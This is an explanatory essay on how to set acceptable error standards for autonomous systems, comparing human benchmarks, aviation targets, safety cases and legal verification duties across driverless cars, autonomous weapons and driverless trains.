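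The German commission used vaccination to explain when a rule that harms a few people can be fair to them. Compulsory vaccination injures some people, but before anyone knows who they will be, it is in everyone's interest because it lowers everyone's risk. The commission applied the same reasoning to programming cars to minimise casualties in unavoidable crashes, but only where the programming reduces every road user's risk "in equal measure". The cars in the example would fail that condition, because cyclists know in advance that their risk will go up.

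Lower average risk is therefore not enough if a cyclist is entitled to object. Koopman and Widen agree, calling a positive risk balance necessary but insufficient.

Supporters of the average standard can reply by adding a condition that protects each group. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an independent expert group for the European Commission, recommends that automated cars put no category of road user at more risk than conventional driving does. The condition applies to each new model or update, so a company could not offset a dangerous release with the good record of its other cars.

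However, if a regulator kept the cars in the example off the road until the software detected cyclists properly, 170 more people would die in each year of waiting. A partial launch might prevent most of these deaths. If half of the car occupants saved were on motorways, where there are no cyclists, allowing the cars only there would save 100 people a year without endangering cyclists.

Someone also has to decide which groups count. Koopman and Widen suggest road workers, children, people with limited mobility and people with darker skin, among others. With enough groups, deaths in at least one will rise by chance in almost any year, so regulators would need to name the groups beforehand and decide how much evidence of a rise should stop a launch.

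### A low standard that never rises

Another objection is that a minimum standard based on average people could permanently limit safety. A manufacturer whose cars are 10% safer than people already has its licence and may see little reason to spend more on safety. On the earlier figures, cars that stayed 10% safer would save 2,960 lives a year once they drove 80% of all miles, against 26,640 if they became 90% safer. Almost nine tenths of the benefit would therefore depend on improvements that the standard does not require. The European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for safer roads, made a related complaint in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), arguing that the European experts should have taken a stronger stance on the baseline.

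The usual answer is a duty to keep improving. The German commission held that manufacturers must continuously optimise their systems, including those already delivered, where technologically possible and reasonable. A company whose cars already outperform people could easily argue that further improvement isn't reasonable. A licence that expired unless the crash rate fell by a stated amount would be harder to evade.

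The human average will also change. RAND's *The Road to Zero* proposes eliminating American road deaths by 2050 through lower speeds, better road design and better trauma care, as well as automation. If such measures work, a standard fixed at today's average will become too easy. But the German commission also warned that people lose skills they no longer practise, so human drivers could get worse as machines take over, which would weaken a standard that followed them. A regulator could guard against both problems by recording the human crash rate when the first cars launch, measuring it again each year, and holding machines to whichever figure is lower.

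## The case for demanding far fewer errors than people make

Some critics think human error is too low a bar, whichever humans are used for comparison. *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (Conner, 2026) compares the approach to judging a new seat belt by whether it works as well as no belt. Conner describes a rule proposed by the American campaign group Families for Safe Streets. Driverless cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average across the conditions in which they are allowed to operate, and never less safe than human drivers in any one of them. The group wants the multiple to rise towards 100 over time.

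One argument for a stricter standard is that machines can do better than people. Software does not drink or get tired, and its sensors can cover every direction at once. Conner notes Waymo's claim that its cars are already about eight to twelve times safer than human drivers. If a company can build cars that cause 100 deaths where people would cause 1,000, a regulator who requires only parity accepts 900 preventable deaths. This argument is stronger for crashes than for perception, because much of the cars' advantage may come from eliminating drunk driving. A low crash rate is therefore weak evidence that a car recognises an unfamiliar object as well as a sober person does.

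People also tend to tolerate less risk when someone else imposes it than when they choose it themselves. A driver can slow down or stay at home in fog, while a passenger in a driverless car has handed those decisions to a company. The argument is less clear for pedestrians, who never agreed to the risk from human drivers either.

Cars that run the same software also share its flaws. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 fails to recognise a certain kind of road barrier. Among 1,000 drivers, about one will have the problem. If there is instead a 1 in 1,000 chance that a company's software has it, usually none of the company's 1,000 cars will, but occasionally all of them will. The average is one faulty driver in both cases, so the difference matters only to someone who thinks a sudden cluster of crashes is worse than the same number spread out. Sharing software also makes repairs easier, since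 one update can fix every car. But the company has to notice the flaw and the fix has to work, and most of Waymo's known school-bus violations came after its fix.

### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Supporters of a stricter bar often point to industries that set absolute targets. The best-known target is in aviation, where a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach a billion hours.

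The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces the figure to the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned in three steps:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them came from the aircraft's systems, so system failures should cause no more than one severe accident per ten million hours.
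3. Checking that total meant analysing every system together, which was impractical. The authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft had 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, which is one per billion hours.

*AMJ25.1309*, the European counterpart to the American guidance, describes the number 100 as assumed "arbitrarily". The starting accident rate is also uncertain. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, starts with about four accidents per million hours in the 1970s and reaches the same target by adding a deliberate improvement. On Vincent's account, the target cut the risk from systems by three quarters, whereas on the FAA's it held that risk at its existing level.

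The standard example of an absolute target began as a share of aviation's existing accident rate. It also leaves out human error. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of mistakes by crew or maintenance staff. If a warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, analysts may assume that the crew will respond correctly.

Less serious failures may happen more often:

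| Worst effect of the failure | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor: passengers suffer discomfort | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major: passengers suffer distress and possibly injury | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous: a few people suffer serious or fatal injury | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic: many people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

Engineers then divide each allowance among components, using fault trees like those described earlier. In one of the FAA's examples, a catastrophe requires two faults. One has a probability of 2.5 in ten million during a 2.5-hour flight. The other can go unnoticed for 1,000 hours and has a 4 in 1,000 chance of already being present. Multiplying the two probabilities gives one in a billion. The FAA would still reject the design, because its limit for a hidden fault of this kind is 1 in 1,000. It also forbids any design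 in which a single failure would be catastrophic, however unlikely. The FAA warns that the probabilities are not goals for the accident rate.

A pedestrian detector doesn't clearly belong in any one row of the table. A car that hits a pedestrian usually injures or kills one person, which corresponds to "hazardous" and a limit of one failure per ten million hours. At an average speed of 30 mph, the American rate of one death per 74 million miles is about one death per 2.5 million hours. If all perception failures counted as one condition, the hazardous limit would make the car roughly four times safer than average driving, and the catastrophic limit about 400 times safer.

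### How far machine learning is from that target

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of the US National Academies, compares aviation-style targets with what machine learning achieves. The report, which covers knowledge up to the end of 2024, cites an accuracy of 97.0% for the best vision algorithm on ImageNet, a standard test of recognising objects in photographs. The committee calls an error rate of 10⁻⁹ a common baseline for safety-critical systems and concludes that existing machine-learning methods cannot close the gap alone. Its chair, the engineer George Pappas, is quoted in Frueh's *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) as saying that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%, while safety engineers want errors of 10⁻⁹.

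The gap between the two figures is large, but subtracting one from the other does not measure it, because the first is a share of photographs and the aviation target is a rate per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour, and software that mislabelled 3% of them would make 1,080 errors. Most of those would probably do no harm, because the object is far away or a later picture corrects the mistake. Converting one figure into the other therefore requires a model of the whole vehicle.

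In Frueh's account, another committee member, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, said that machine-learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, while safety engineers worry about the worst case, especially where a mistake could kill someone. A detector could have 99.9% average accuracy and still miss nearly every person in a wheelchair at night.

The committee wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when the detector is wrong, for example by adding radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It does not ask for a detector that errs once in a billion. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each missed 3% of pedestrians, and their misses were independent, all three would miss the same pedestrian 27 times in a million. Getting below one in a billion would take six such sensors. But real sensors' misses are not independent. A parked van can hide a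 child from all of them, and a fourth or fifth sensor on the same roof would not help. The committee also wants detectors that report their own uncertainty, so that a car can slow down and gather more data.

The National Academies committee notes in the first chapter of its report that tolerable risk depends on the use. Traffic lights might need only the lowest of four standard safety integrity levels, while an airliner's electronic flight controls need the highest. The committee adds that setting the tolerable risk too low can hold back innovation. Anyone who wants to apply aviation's target to cars therefore has to justify it for cars.

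### Weapons that choose their own targets

A stricter standard can also require AI to outperform people by some margin. Mary Cummings, a professor of robotics and former US Navy fighter pilot, argued for such a margin in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She distinguished fixed targets, such as buildings and bridges, from targets that move or appear during the fighting.

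She thinks weapons such as the Tomahawk cruise missile are already much more accurate than pilots against fixed, well-mapped targets. The serious mistakes happen earlier, when people choose the target. In 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because intelligence staff had supplied the wrong coordinates.

Moving targets are harder for everyone to identify. In 1994, American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Cummings accepts that people under time pressure often make such errors, but she still wants proof that any weapon that selects changing targets is "significantly better than humans in similar circumstances". It would have to be better at identifying the target, responding to new events and following the rules of engagement.

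Heller, by contrast, would accept a weapon that performs at least as well as soldiers. Both compare the machine with people in real combat conditions, but they disagree about how much better it must be. Cummings does not give a number, and "significantly" could mean by a large amount or merely by more than chance would explain. She puts the burden of proof on manufacturers and the armed forces, and would end American manufacturers' legal protection from liability for battlefield accidents. She thinks armies would be obliged to use a weapon that did pass.

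Cummings also concedes that nobody has worked out how to certify that such a system outperforms people. In 2019 she judged computer vision too unreliable for these targets, partly because software had failed to recognise a school bus in an unusual position. Newer systems may do much better, but improved accuracy does not solve the certification problem.

### What the public asks for

The British government has sought the public's views on the human benchmark. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and a rural part of Norfolk. Each place had one workshop for drivers and one for non-drivers. Participants questioned an expert, discussed casualty figures and considered how a driverless car should behave in various situations.

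Most participants rejected the average driver as a standard for automated cars. Some rural non-drivers did not want a human benchmark at all, and compared driving with surgery, where they thought automated systems should outperform people. Others were more forgiving, including a non-driver in Leicester who said that people allow human drivers some leniency and should give automated cars the same chance.

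Support for the "careful and competent" driver benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. However, the organisers had shown participants a graph that placed such a driver well above average, and the researchers concluded that people accepted the benchmark only when they understood it that way. The researchers then recommended criteria that equate it with "only the standard of the very best drivers". Some of the 73% may therefore have endorsed a higher standard than the law sets. The sample was also too small and selective to represent the country.

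DG Cities, a London innovation company that helped to run the workshops, has put the question in surveys. DG Cities' *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* gives the share of respondents who would use an automated vehicle at different levels of safety:

| Safety compared with a competent and careful driver | Would use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| As safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
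| Much safer | About 75% |

Most people would not accept parity with human drivers but would accept a slight improvement. In a second survey, in February 2025, the share who would support widespread use of these vehicles in Britain was almost twice as high if they would bring 10% fewer deaths and serious injuries rather than no change. These answers support a standard above human performance, but give little support to one ten times higher.

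Earlier researchers got a larger number. In 2018, when very few people had ridden in a driverless car, they asked people what risk they would accept, a method that FenderBender's *Survey Says Autonomous Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018) calls an expressed-preference approach. Respondents said self-driving cars must be about four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers, according to Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018). That means 75% to 80% fewer deaths.

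People may ask for a high safety figure partly out of distrust. Someone who expects companies to exaggerate might ask for five times the safety in the hope of getting twice. Carey (2022) reported a British survey with 2,500 responses in which 30% believed that self-driving vehicles would be safer than traditional ones and 44% disagreed. When the workshop organisers asked which evidence people would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver.

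### What people accept in use

Survey answers are a poor guide to what people will tolerate. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars* finds 73% of Britons uneasy about driverless cars, the highest share in the study. YouGov's *How do Londoners feel about self-driving cars?* reports that most Londoners are uncomfortable with such cars but tend to believe they will one day be as safe as human-driven ones. Meeting a safety target might therefore not remove their discomfort.

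It is also hard to tell from people's behaviour what risks they accept. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the 1,280 Los Angeles County residents surveyed doubted the safety of services such as Waymo, and that only 5% had recently used one. Some of the rest may have rejected the risk, but others may live outside the service area or own a car. Passengers also accept the risk only for themselves, not for nearby cyclists.

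In the British workshops, rural non-drivers pressed hardest for a standard above human driving, but several of them said they would use an automated bus because they believed someone would have tested it thoroughly. Most of the drivers in Stirling and Norfolk wanted to wait for data. People already board buses without asking for the driver's accident record. They may want a trustworthy check from a regulator more than a particular error rate.

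### Defining and proving "much better"

British officials object that nobody has defined a standard above the careful and competent driver, and the workshops support this objection. Participants suggested several higher standards: the top 5% of drivers, an experienced driving instructor, and someone taking an advanced driving test. One thought that half of all drivers already met the existing standard.

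The tenfold rule at least sets a number, and a large multiple makes the choice of comparison group matter less. If attentive, sober drivers crash at two thirds of the average rate, a car ten times safer than average is still almost seven times safer than they are. A large multiple also limits how much one group can be harmed for the benefit of others. In the earlier example with 1,000 deaths a year, a tenfold improvement would leave 100 in total. Cyclists already suffered 100, so they could not end up worse off, but smaller groups such as road workers could.

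A high bar also delays deployment. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, blames part of the delay on the illusion that we are all above-average drivers. Drivers who wrongly believe they are twice as safe as average will think an average machine doubles their risk. That is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of their own driving, but it does not address the concern of a pedestrian who wants fewer dangerous drivers, human or machine.

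The harder objection is that a very low error rate may be impossible to demonstrate before use, since failures that rare take an enormous amount of driving to observe. Aviation engineers calculate such rates instead, from the known failure rates of components. But the FAA sets numerical probabilities only for hazards that engineers can control statistically, such as parts that fail at a known rate. When a vision system misidentifies an overturned bus, the mistake is closer to a design error than to a breakdown. For design errors in complex systems, the FAA relies on a disciplined development process, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Aviation's example therefore supports strict engineering of perception software more clearly than it supports a numerical limit on misses.

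A machine learning system's ability to detect unfamiliar objects depends on its training data having covered the important ways objects vary, and the National Academies committee accepts that engineers cannot check this coverage before deployment. Yet the workshop participants expected to demand much more proof of safety before deployment than after it, when regulators would have far more evidence to show them.

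## The case that error rates alone cannot justify deployment

Some critics object to relying on any error-rate standard, even one that requires machines to be wrong only a tenth as often as people. They accept that a machine's error rate matters, but think that beating the human rate is at most part of the case for using the machine.

### Which people the machine misses

A person the detector misses is in more danger on the track than on a platform. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, tested whether people consider this when judging a train's detector. In each of three experiments, 33 members of the public watched 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red patches marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed them by hand to control which mistakes appeared. Participants rated the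 system from 0 to 100 and explained their ratings.

An instruction video told participants that the AI's only task was to detect people and that it could not judge danger. They still rated it lower when the situation was dangerous. The table shows average ratings for cases where the AI missed someone who was relatively hard to see.

| Position of the missed person | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
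|---|---|---|---|
| In the train's path, under 40 metres away | 36 | 38 | 45 |
| In the train's path, over 80 metres away | 62 | 57 | 68 |
| Outside the path, under 40 metres away | 69 | 69 | 75 |
| Outside the path, over 80 metres away | 82 | 80 | 85 |

Missing someone in plain sight, when the AI should have found detection easy, lowered the average rating from 66 to 54, a larger change than any other factor produced. The number of images affected mattered little. In the first experiment, ratings were lower when the AI missed someone in three images than in two, but missing them in all ten lowered ratings no further.

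Participants rated false alarms more leniently than misses, 79 against 65 on average. The gap disappeared when the person or object was outside the train's path and more than 40 metres away, so participants seem to have judged errors more by their danger than by their type.

The way Müller asked the question also changed the result. When participants rated a sequence with an obvious miss as a whole, they gave it 54, but their ratings of its ten separate images averaged 69. Miss rates similarly depend on whether one counts images or people, so anyone who compares a machine with a driver has to choose the unit before counting. If a detector misses a person in three images out of ten, its miss rate is 30% per image, but zero per person if one detection is enough.

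These ratings are opinions about danger, and the participants were neither train drivers nor safety auditors. Müller worries that auditors, too, might judge a detector on whether it avoids collisions, though its task is only to find people. That would be a mistake for an engineer, because a detector that does not know where the track is will probably miss a crouching person on the track about as often as one on the platform, and both misses are evidence of the same fault. But the person's position matters a great deal to a regulator deciding whether the train may run.

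The argument therefore applies to a simple count of misses, but not to every error rate. A regulator could set a separate limit on how often the system misses people who are in the train's path and within its braking distance. It is harder to decide how much worse it is to miss something that people would easily see. A human supervisor would be more likely to catch such a miss than one involving something people also find hard to see, so it may do less harm. But it also suggests that the machine fails in ways its designers cannot predict.

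### A thousand copies of one system

The systems in a fleet can also all make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 people each encounter 10,000 equally common hazards once, and each person misses 1% of them, independently of the others. Now suppose 1,000 copies of one system replace those people, and every copy misses the same 1%.

| | 1,000 people | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Total misses in 10 million encounters | About 100,000 | 100,000 |
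| Hazards that every observer misses | Practically none | 100 |
| Hazards that no observer misses | Fewer than one, on average | 9,900 |
| Chance that two observers both miss a hazard | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The error rates are identical, but a second observer helps far more with people than with copies. If a mattress falls onto a motorway, the chance that the first three people to pass all fail to notice it is one in a million, compared with one in 100 for the first three copies. If those three copies fail, the other 997 will fail as well.

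The copies' error rate is also more likely to change. Suppose one of the 10,000 hazards is a type of delivery robot, which becomes popular and soon makes up 5% of all encounters. The people still miss 1% of the hazards they meet. The copies have a 99% chance of recognising the robot, in which case their miss rate falls slightly, to 0.95%. If they don't recognise it, their miss rate rises to almost 6%. An overall error rate measured before the robot became popular would have been 1% in both cases.

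The example exaggerates the difference. Real people share errors too, since almost everyone finds it hard to see a pedestrian in dark clothes at night. Copies of a system see the same object from different angles and in different light, so they will not all miss it. But the example shows that evaluators also need to know the share of hazards that two observers both miss.

### The duty to verify a target

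The law of war also governs how an attacker reaches a decision. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges anyone who plans or decides to launch an attack to take every feasible step to confirm that its targets are military. Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, stresses that this is a duty of conduct, not of result. The states that negotiated the treaty rejected an absolute duty to identify targets correctly. An attacker who checks properly may have complied despite making an honest mistake, while one who fires without checking has breached the duty even if the person hit happens to be a soldier.

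A low error rate is therefore not enough. Suppose a weapon misidentifies 2% of the objects it attacks, while soldiers in the same situation misidentify 5%. If an operator could halve the weapon's errors by looking at its camera picture, without any military disadvantage, then on Sari's account the operator would have to look, even though the weapon's error rate was already lower than the soldiers'.

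Sari thinks a machine could carry out all of the verification when waiting for a human to check would destroy most of the military advantage, provided the machine reached the required certainty and the military benefit outweighed the likely harm to civilians. States disagree on the level of certainty required. Norway's military manual requires a target to be more likely than not lawful, while the French and Spanish manuals require reasonable certainty. Sari thinks the level should vary with what the attack would gain and the harm a mistake would cause.

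The duty also applies to each target. Someone who knows that rocket launchers are lawful targets must still verify that the vehicle on the screen is a launcher and not a lorry. Sari concludes that nobody can complete this verification at the moment they switch on a weapon that will find its own targets. The Israeli Harpy, for example, circles an area and searches for enemy radars. People decide beforehand that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets, but the weapon determines whether a signal comes from one.

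This conclusion conflicts with the position of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which holds that humans must make the legal assessments before activation. Sari replies that there is no particular target to assess at that point. Applied consistently, the committee's position would make every weapon that selects its own targets illegal, which the committee does not claim.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Wood (2026) argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that this responsibility falls on the people who attack and not on their equipment, since a bomb cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. A weapon that often confuses tractors with tanks is not illegal in itself, but there are places where nobody may use it.

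Wood's main example is an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians inside. The attacker can use a bomb, which would kill everyone in the building, or an armed drone that recognises uniforms and weapons. The drone sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle, so the attacker expects it to shoot three to five civilians. Wood supposes the target is important enough to justify up to 20 civilian deaths. The bomb would then be proportionate, but the attacker would still have to choose the drone because it would kill fewer civilians.

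Wood and Sari both reject a general ban on autonomous weapons, but they disagree about what happens after launch. For Wood, the drone merely executes a process, so a person makes the legal choice when deploying it. On this view, the target is the building, and the civilians who die are incidental harm. Sari thinks verification continues after activation and the machine does some of it. If the duty to verify covers everyone the drone shoots at, as Sari's reading suggests, shooting a cleaner is a verification mistake. The attacker would have to ask whether a better check was feasible, even though the bomb would have been worse.

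Sari's reading fits the treaty's wording better, since the treaty requires attackers to verify "the objectives to be attacked". Wood's example is persuasive mainly because the only alternative to the drone is a bomb. If soldiers could raid the building and make fewer mistakes, the drone's advantage would disappear.

Error rates still matter on both accounts. A commander who follows Wood must know what the weapon does badly and whether the area contains anything it is likely to confuse with a target. One who follows Sari must know whether a human check would be more reliable. Both need the error rate in that place and against those targets, because an average over many battles could be seriously misleading.

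### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least one American missile hit a primary school in the town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), while *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the toll at more than 170, most of them pupils.

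The available accounts point to out-of-date records. The school was on the same block as Revolutionary Guards' navy buildings, and The New York Times (2026) reported that the school's site had once belonged to the base. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder, an analyst had noted changes there years earlier, but the note was missed and military computer systems did not share data. The information was publicly available, since Reuters found that the school had its own website, according to Air Force Times.

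The role of AI is less clear. American commanders were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and suggests targets. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) describes an unreleased Pentagon review that reportedly attributed the strike to reliance on Maven, as well as to outdated intelligence and to cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm.

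Nobody can yet responsibly say how much of the blame for the strike belongs to AI. Official findings would help, but the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished on 23 October, according to EconoTimes. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, but that does not establish what the software did. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said he believed that a person made the final decision.

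If the press accounts are right, however, a test of Maven's ability to recognise objects could have missed the problem. Software that perfectly identified a military building in an old photograph would still be wrong about the school that had replaced it. Human analysts working from the same photograph would probably have made the same mistake, so a comparison would have shown no difference between them and the software. Better perception might still have helped if someone had given the software recent images.

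The speed of the campaign may also have mattered. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed half an hour to check that each record was current, the checks would take more than 500 hours of work. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials believed the AI systems had largely worked as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

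Speed can increase the number of mistakes even as the error rate falls. Suppose analysts without software choose 100 targets a day and get 2% wrong, while analysts with software choose 1,000 and get 1% wrong. The error rate halves, but the number of wrongly chosen targets rises from two a day to ten.

Sari's account of verification addresses this kind of failure more directly than an error rate does. Sari cites Danish and Norwegian military manuals that require attackers to keep checking a target with sufficiently recent intelligence until they strike, even if it is on an approved list. In March, people briefed on the American investigation told The New York Times that it was still unclear who had failed to verify the data.

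### Safety cases, monitoring and limits on use

Critics of error rates usually want a safety case, which UN Regulation No. 185 would also require of carmakers if it comes into force. For a driverless train, the main claim might be that the train is acceptably safe on a particular line. Engineers would divide this into smaller claims: that the detector finds people within braking distance, that the train stops if dirt covers the camera, and that the map of level crossings is current. They would need evidence for each claim, and the detector's error rate would support only the first.

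The assumption that the map is up to date is the sort that failed in Minab. A good safety case would name the person responsible for updating the records and explain how others would notice a missed update. But the people writing it can only defend assumptions they have thought of, and a company that wants approval has little reason to look for awkward ones. An independent reviewer therefore matters at least as much as the safety case itself.

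Monitoring after release can catch some problems that were missed before it. Later violations revealed that Waymo's school-bus fix had not worked. But monitoring requires suitable records, which armed forces may not have. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike* (2026) reports that an American military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular airstrikes had used AI. Without that information, investigators cannot compare mistakes in strikes that used AI with those in strikes that did not.

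Limiting how a system is used can prevent harm even if its detector doesn't improve. An operator could restrict a train to daylight or low speeds. An army could program a weapon to break off an attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians. Sari thinks this is possible but would severely reduce the weapon's usefulness.

### The need for a standard of acceptable risk

A safety case still needs a definition of "acceptably safe". Suppose a thorough one concludes that a driverless train will probably kill one person every 20 years. Even if the engineers have done everything right, someone has to decide whether that is too many.

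The standard is often human performance, as it was for Dong and colleagues, or existing accident rates, as in aviation. Writers on the law of war make similar comparisons. Sari would bring in human operators where they are more reliable than the machine, and Wood would want a weapon to recognise uniforms about as well as a soldier in the same situation.

A regulator could avoid the comparison with human error rates by requiring the company to keep reducing risk until the next improvement would cost more than it was worth. This rule requires putting a price on a life. It could also allow a machine that kills more people than the driver it replaced, if improving the machine were expensive enough.

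An operator that limits where a detector is used still needs a human benchmark. Suppose ten people a year walk onto an open railway line and drivers fail to see 1% of them, or one person every ten years. The operator then fences the line, so that only one person a year gets onto it, and installs a detector that misses 5%. The railway now misses one person every 20 years, and the operator can truthfully state in its safety case that risk has fallen. But drivers on the fenced line would miss only one person every 100 years. The fence reduced the risk by more than the detector increased it, and the operator can discover this only by finding out how often drivers fail to see people.

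## Measuring train drivers to set a target for machines

Railway researchers in Germany have spent several years measuring how well train drivers see obstacles, so that regulators can use the results as a target for driverless trains. Some metros already run without drivers because barriers keep people and objects off the track. Most mainline track is open, so a computer that replaces the driver there has to detect people, cars and fallen trees.

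### The reference-system rule

European law gives the researchers a reason to measure drivers. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company can show in three ways that the risk of a new railway system is acceptable. It can follow codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. The existing system, called the "reference system", must be "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level" and still qualify for approval today. It must also have similar functions and interfaces to the new system and operate in similar conditions.

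Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a human driver qualifies. Both work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, which paid for the measurements, but they do not speak for the German railway authority. They point out that the regulation requires only similar functions, so engineers can compare a machine with a driver one function at a time, starting with obstacle detection. They also report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to the human eye. A machine with different sensors would need another route to approval, but they think someone would still have to measure the driver.

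Comparing a machine with a human driver is attractive because it requires measurements of the driver instead of the hard-to-get data needed for an explicit risk estimate. For such an estimate, according to Tagiew (2023) in *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric*, a company would have to show that accidents killing one person happen less than once in ten million hours, and accidents killing more than one less than once in a billion hours. This takes data on timetables, brakes, routes and how often obstacles appear.

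The engineers who planned ATO-Risk, a German project on acceptable risk for automated trains, thought many hazards would need an explicit analysis because they saw no suitable reference system for comparison. The argument for using drivers as the reference also has a gap. Long use has shown that a railway with drivers, signals, fences and level-crossing barriers is acceptably safe, but it does not show how much of that safety comes from the drivers' eyesight.

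### Metrics and methods

DIN (2025), the German standards institute, published a guide to measuring drivers in July 2025. The document, DIN SPEC 91516, is a step short of a full standard. It covers obstacles, signals, damage to the railway and communication with traffic controllers, and gives sample measurements for each. Its metrics for comparing a driver with a machine fall into three groups:

- the probability of failing when needed, or of failing in a given hour
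- reaction time, time to collision, and distance to the obstacle
- the share of accidents avoided

No single metric suits every obstacle. Distance is a poor measure of a driver's alertness if a car pulls onto the track just ahead of the train. Time to collision depends heavily on speed. Researchers can calculate a reaction time only if they know when the obstacle first became visible, which is hard to determine outside a simulator.

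Tagiew rejects a simple miss rate for obstacles on main lines because it ignores how early each obstacle is detected. A driver who sees a car one second before impact does barely better than one who never sees it. Tagiew would instead measure the distance at which a driver or machine has detected a given share of obstacles, such as 95%.

DIN lists four ways to measure drivers:

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show |
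|---|---|---|
| Human reliability analysis, in which analysts estimate the chance of error in a task | An error rate for situations that nobody has observed | Whether real drivers make errors at that rate |
| Driving simulators | Reaction times, misses and false alarms under controlled conditions | How drivers behave when they expect nothing and a mistake could kill |
| Field experiments | Detection distances in real light on real track | Performance in ordinary service, or with many kinds of obstacle |
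| Accident records | How often drivers fail to prevent a collision in service | How often they succeed, or whether they failed to see or to stop |

Tagiew and Balaji consider safety records the most realistic source and human reliability analysis the least. But railway operators rarely publish their records, while analysts can do a reliability analysis at a desk. The ATO-Risk researchers used reliability analysis to produce a table of error probabilities for obstacle detection. A regulator who used that table as a target would compare a machine's measured errors with an estimate of a person's.

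### The ATO-Sense experiments

The largest set of measurements comes from ATO-Sense, a project that ran from January 2021 to October 2023, according to the German Aerospace Center (DLR) page *ATO-Sense*. Researchers tested 43 qualified drivers in two simulators. The 25 drivers at DLR had about ten years' experience on average, and the 18 at the Technical University of Berlin had about seven.

The drivers drove simulated routes and sounded the horn whenever they saw a cube on or beside the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm high, roughly the heights of a child and an adult, and appeared about 800 metres ahead. Some were bright orange, like a German safety vest, and others were a brownish orange with about half the contrast. The trains travelled at 40, 100 or 160 km/h. Drivers used either PZB, the usual German train protection system, or ETCS, a European system that displays signals in the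 cab. On some stretches they drove "on sight", relying on their own view of the track and going no faster than 40 km/h.

The public dataset contains 711 reactions. Cogan, Bosch and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating train drivers’ performance to inform the development of automatic train operation*, analysed 690 and estimated the separate effect of each condition:

| Change in conditions | Effect on reaction time |
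|---|---|
| Smallest apparent size instead of largest | More than four times as long |
| Low contrast instead of high | 25% longer |
| 40 km/h instead of 100 km/h | 136% longer |
| 160 km/h instead of 100 km/h | 29% shorter |
| On-sight driving instead of PZB | 47% shorter |
| ETCS instead of PZB | No significant difference |

Typical reaction times ranged from 1.14 to 15.73 seconds, depending on the conditions. The slowest occurred at 40 km/h, and the cube was still about 625 metres away when the horn sounded. Drivers took 2.36 times as long to react at 40 km/h as at 100 km/h, but the train covered only 0.4 times as much ground each second, so it travelled almost the same distance before they reacted. The drivers seem to have noticed a cube when it looked big enough, whatever the speed. Distance would make a better target here than reaction time, because a regulator who allowed a machine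 15.73 seconds at every speed would let a train at 160 km/h travel 699 of the 800 metres before the machine reacted.

The two simulators also showed the cubes at different apparent sizes. A 180 cm cube 800 metres away should span about 7.7 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). It spanned 7.56 in Berlin but 13.43 at DLR, the size of a real one about 460 metres away. With the bright cube at 100 km/h under PZB, the typical reaction took 5.99 seconds in Berlin and 1.22 at DLR. Cogan and colleagues allowed for the size difference by analysing apparent size, but DLR's raw times would be too strict a target for a machine detecting objects 800 metres away.

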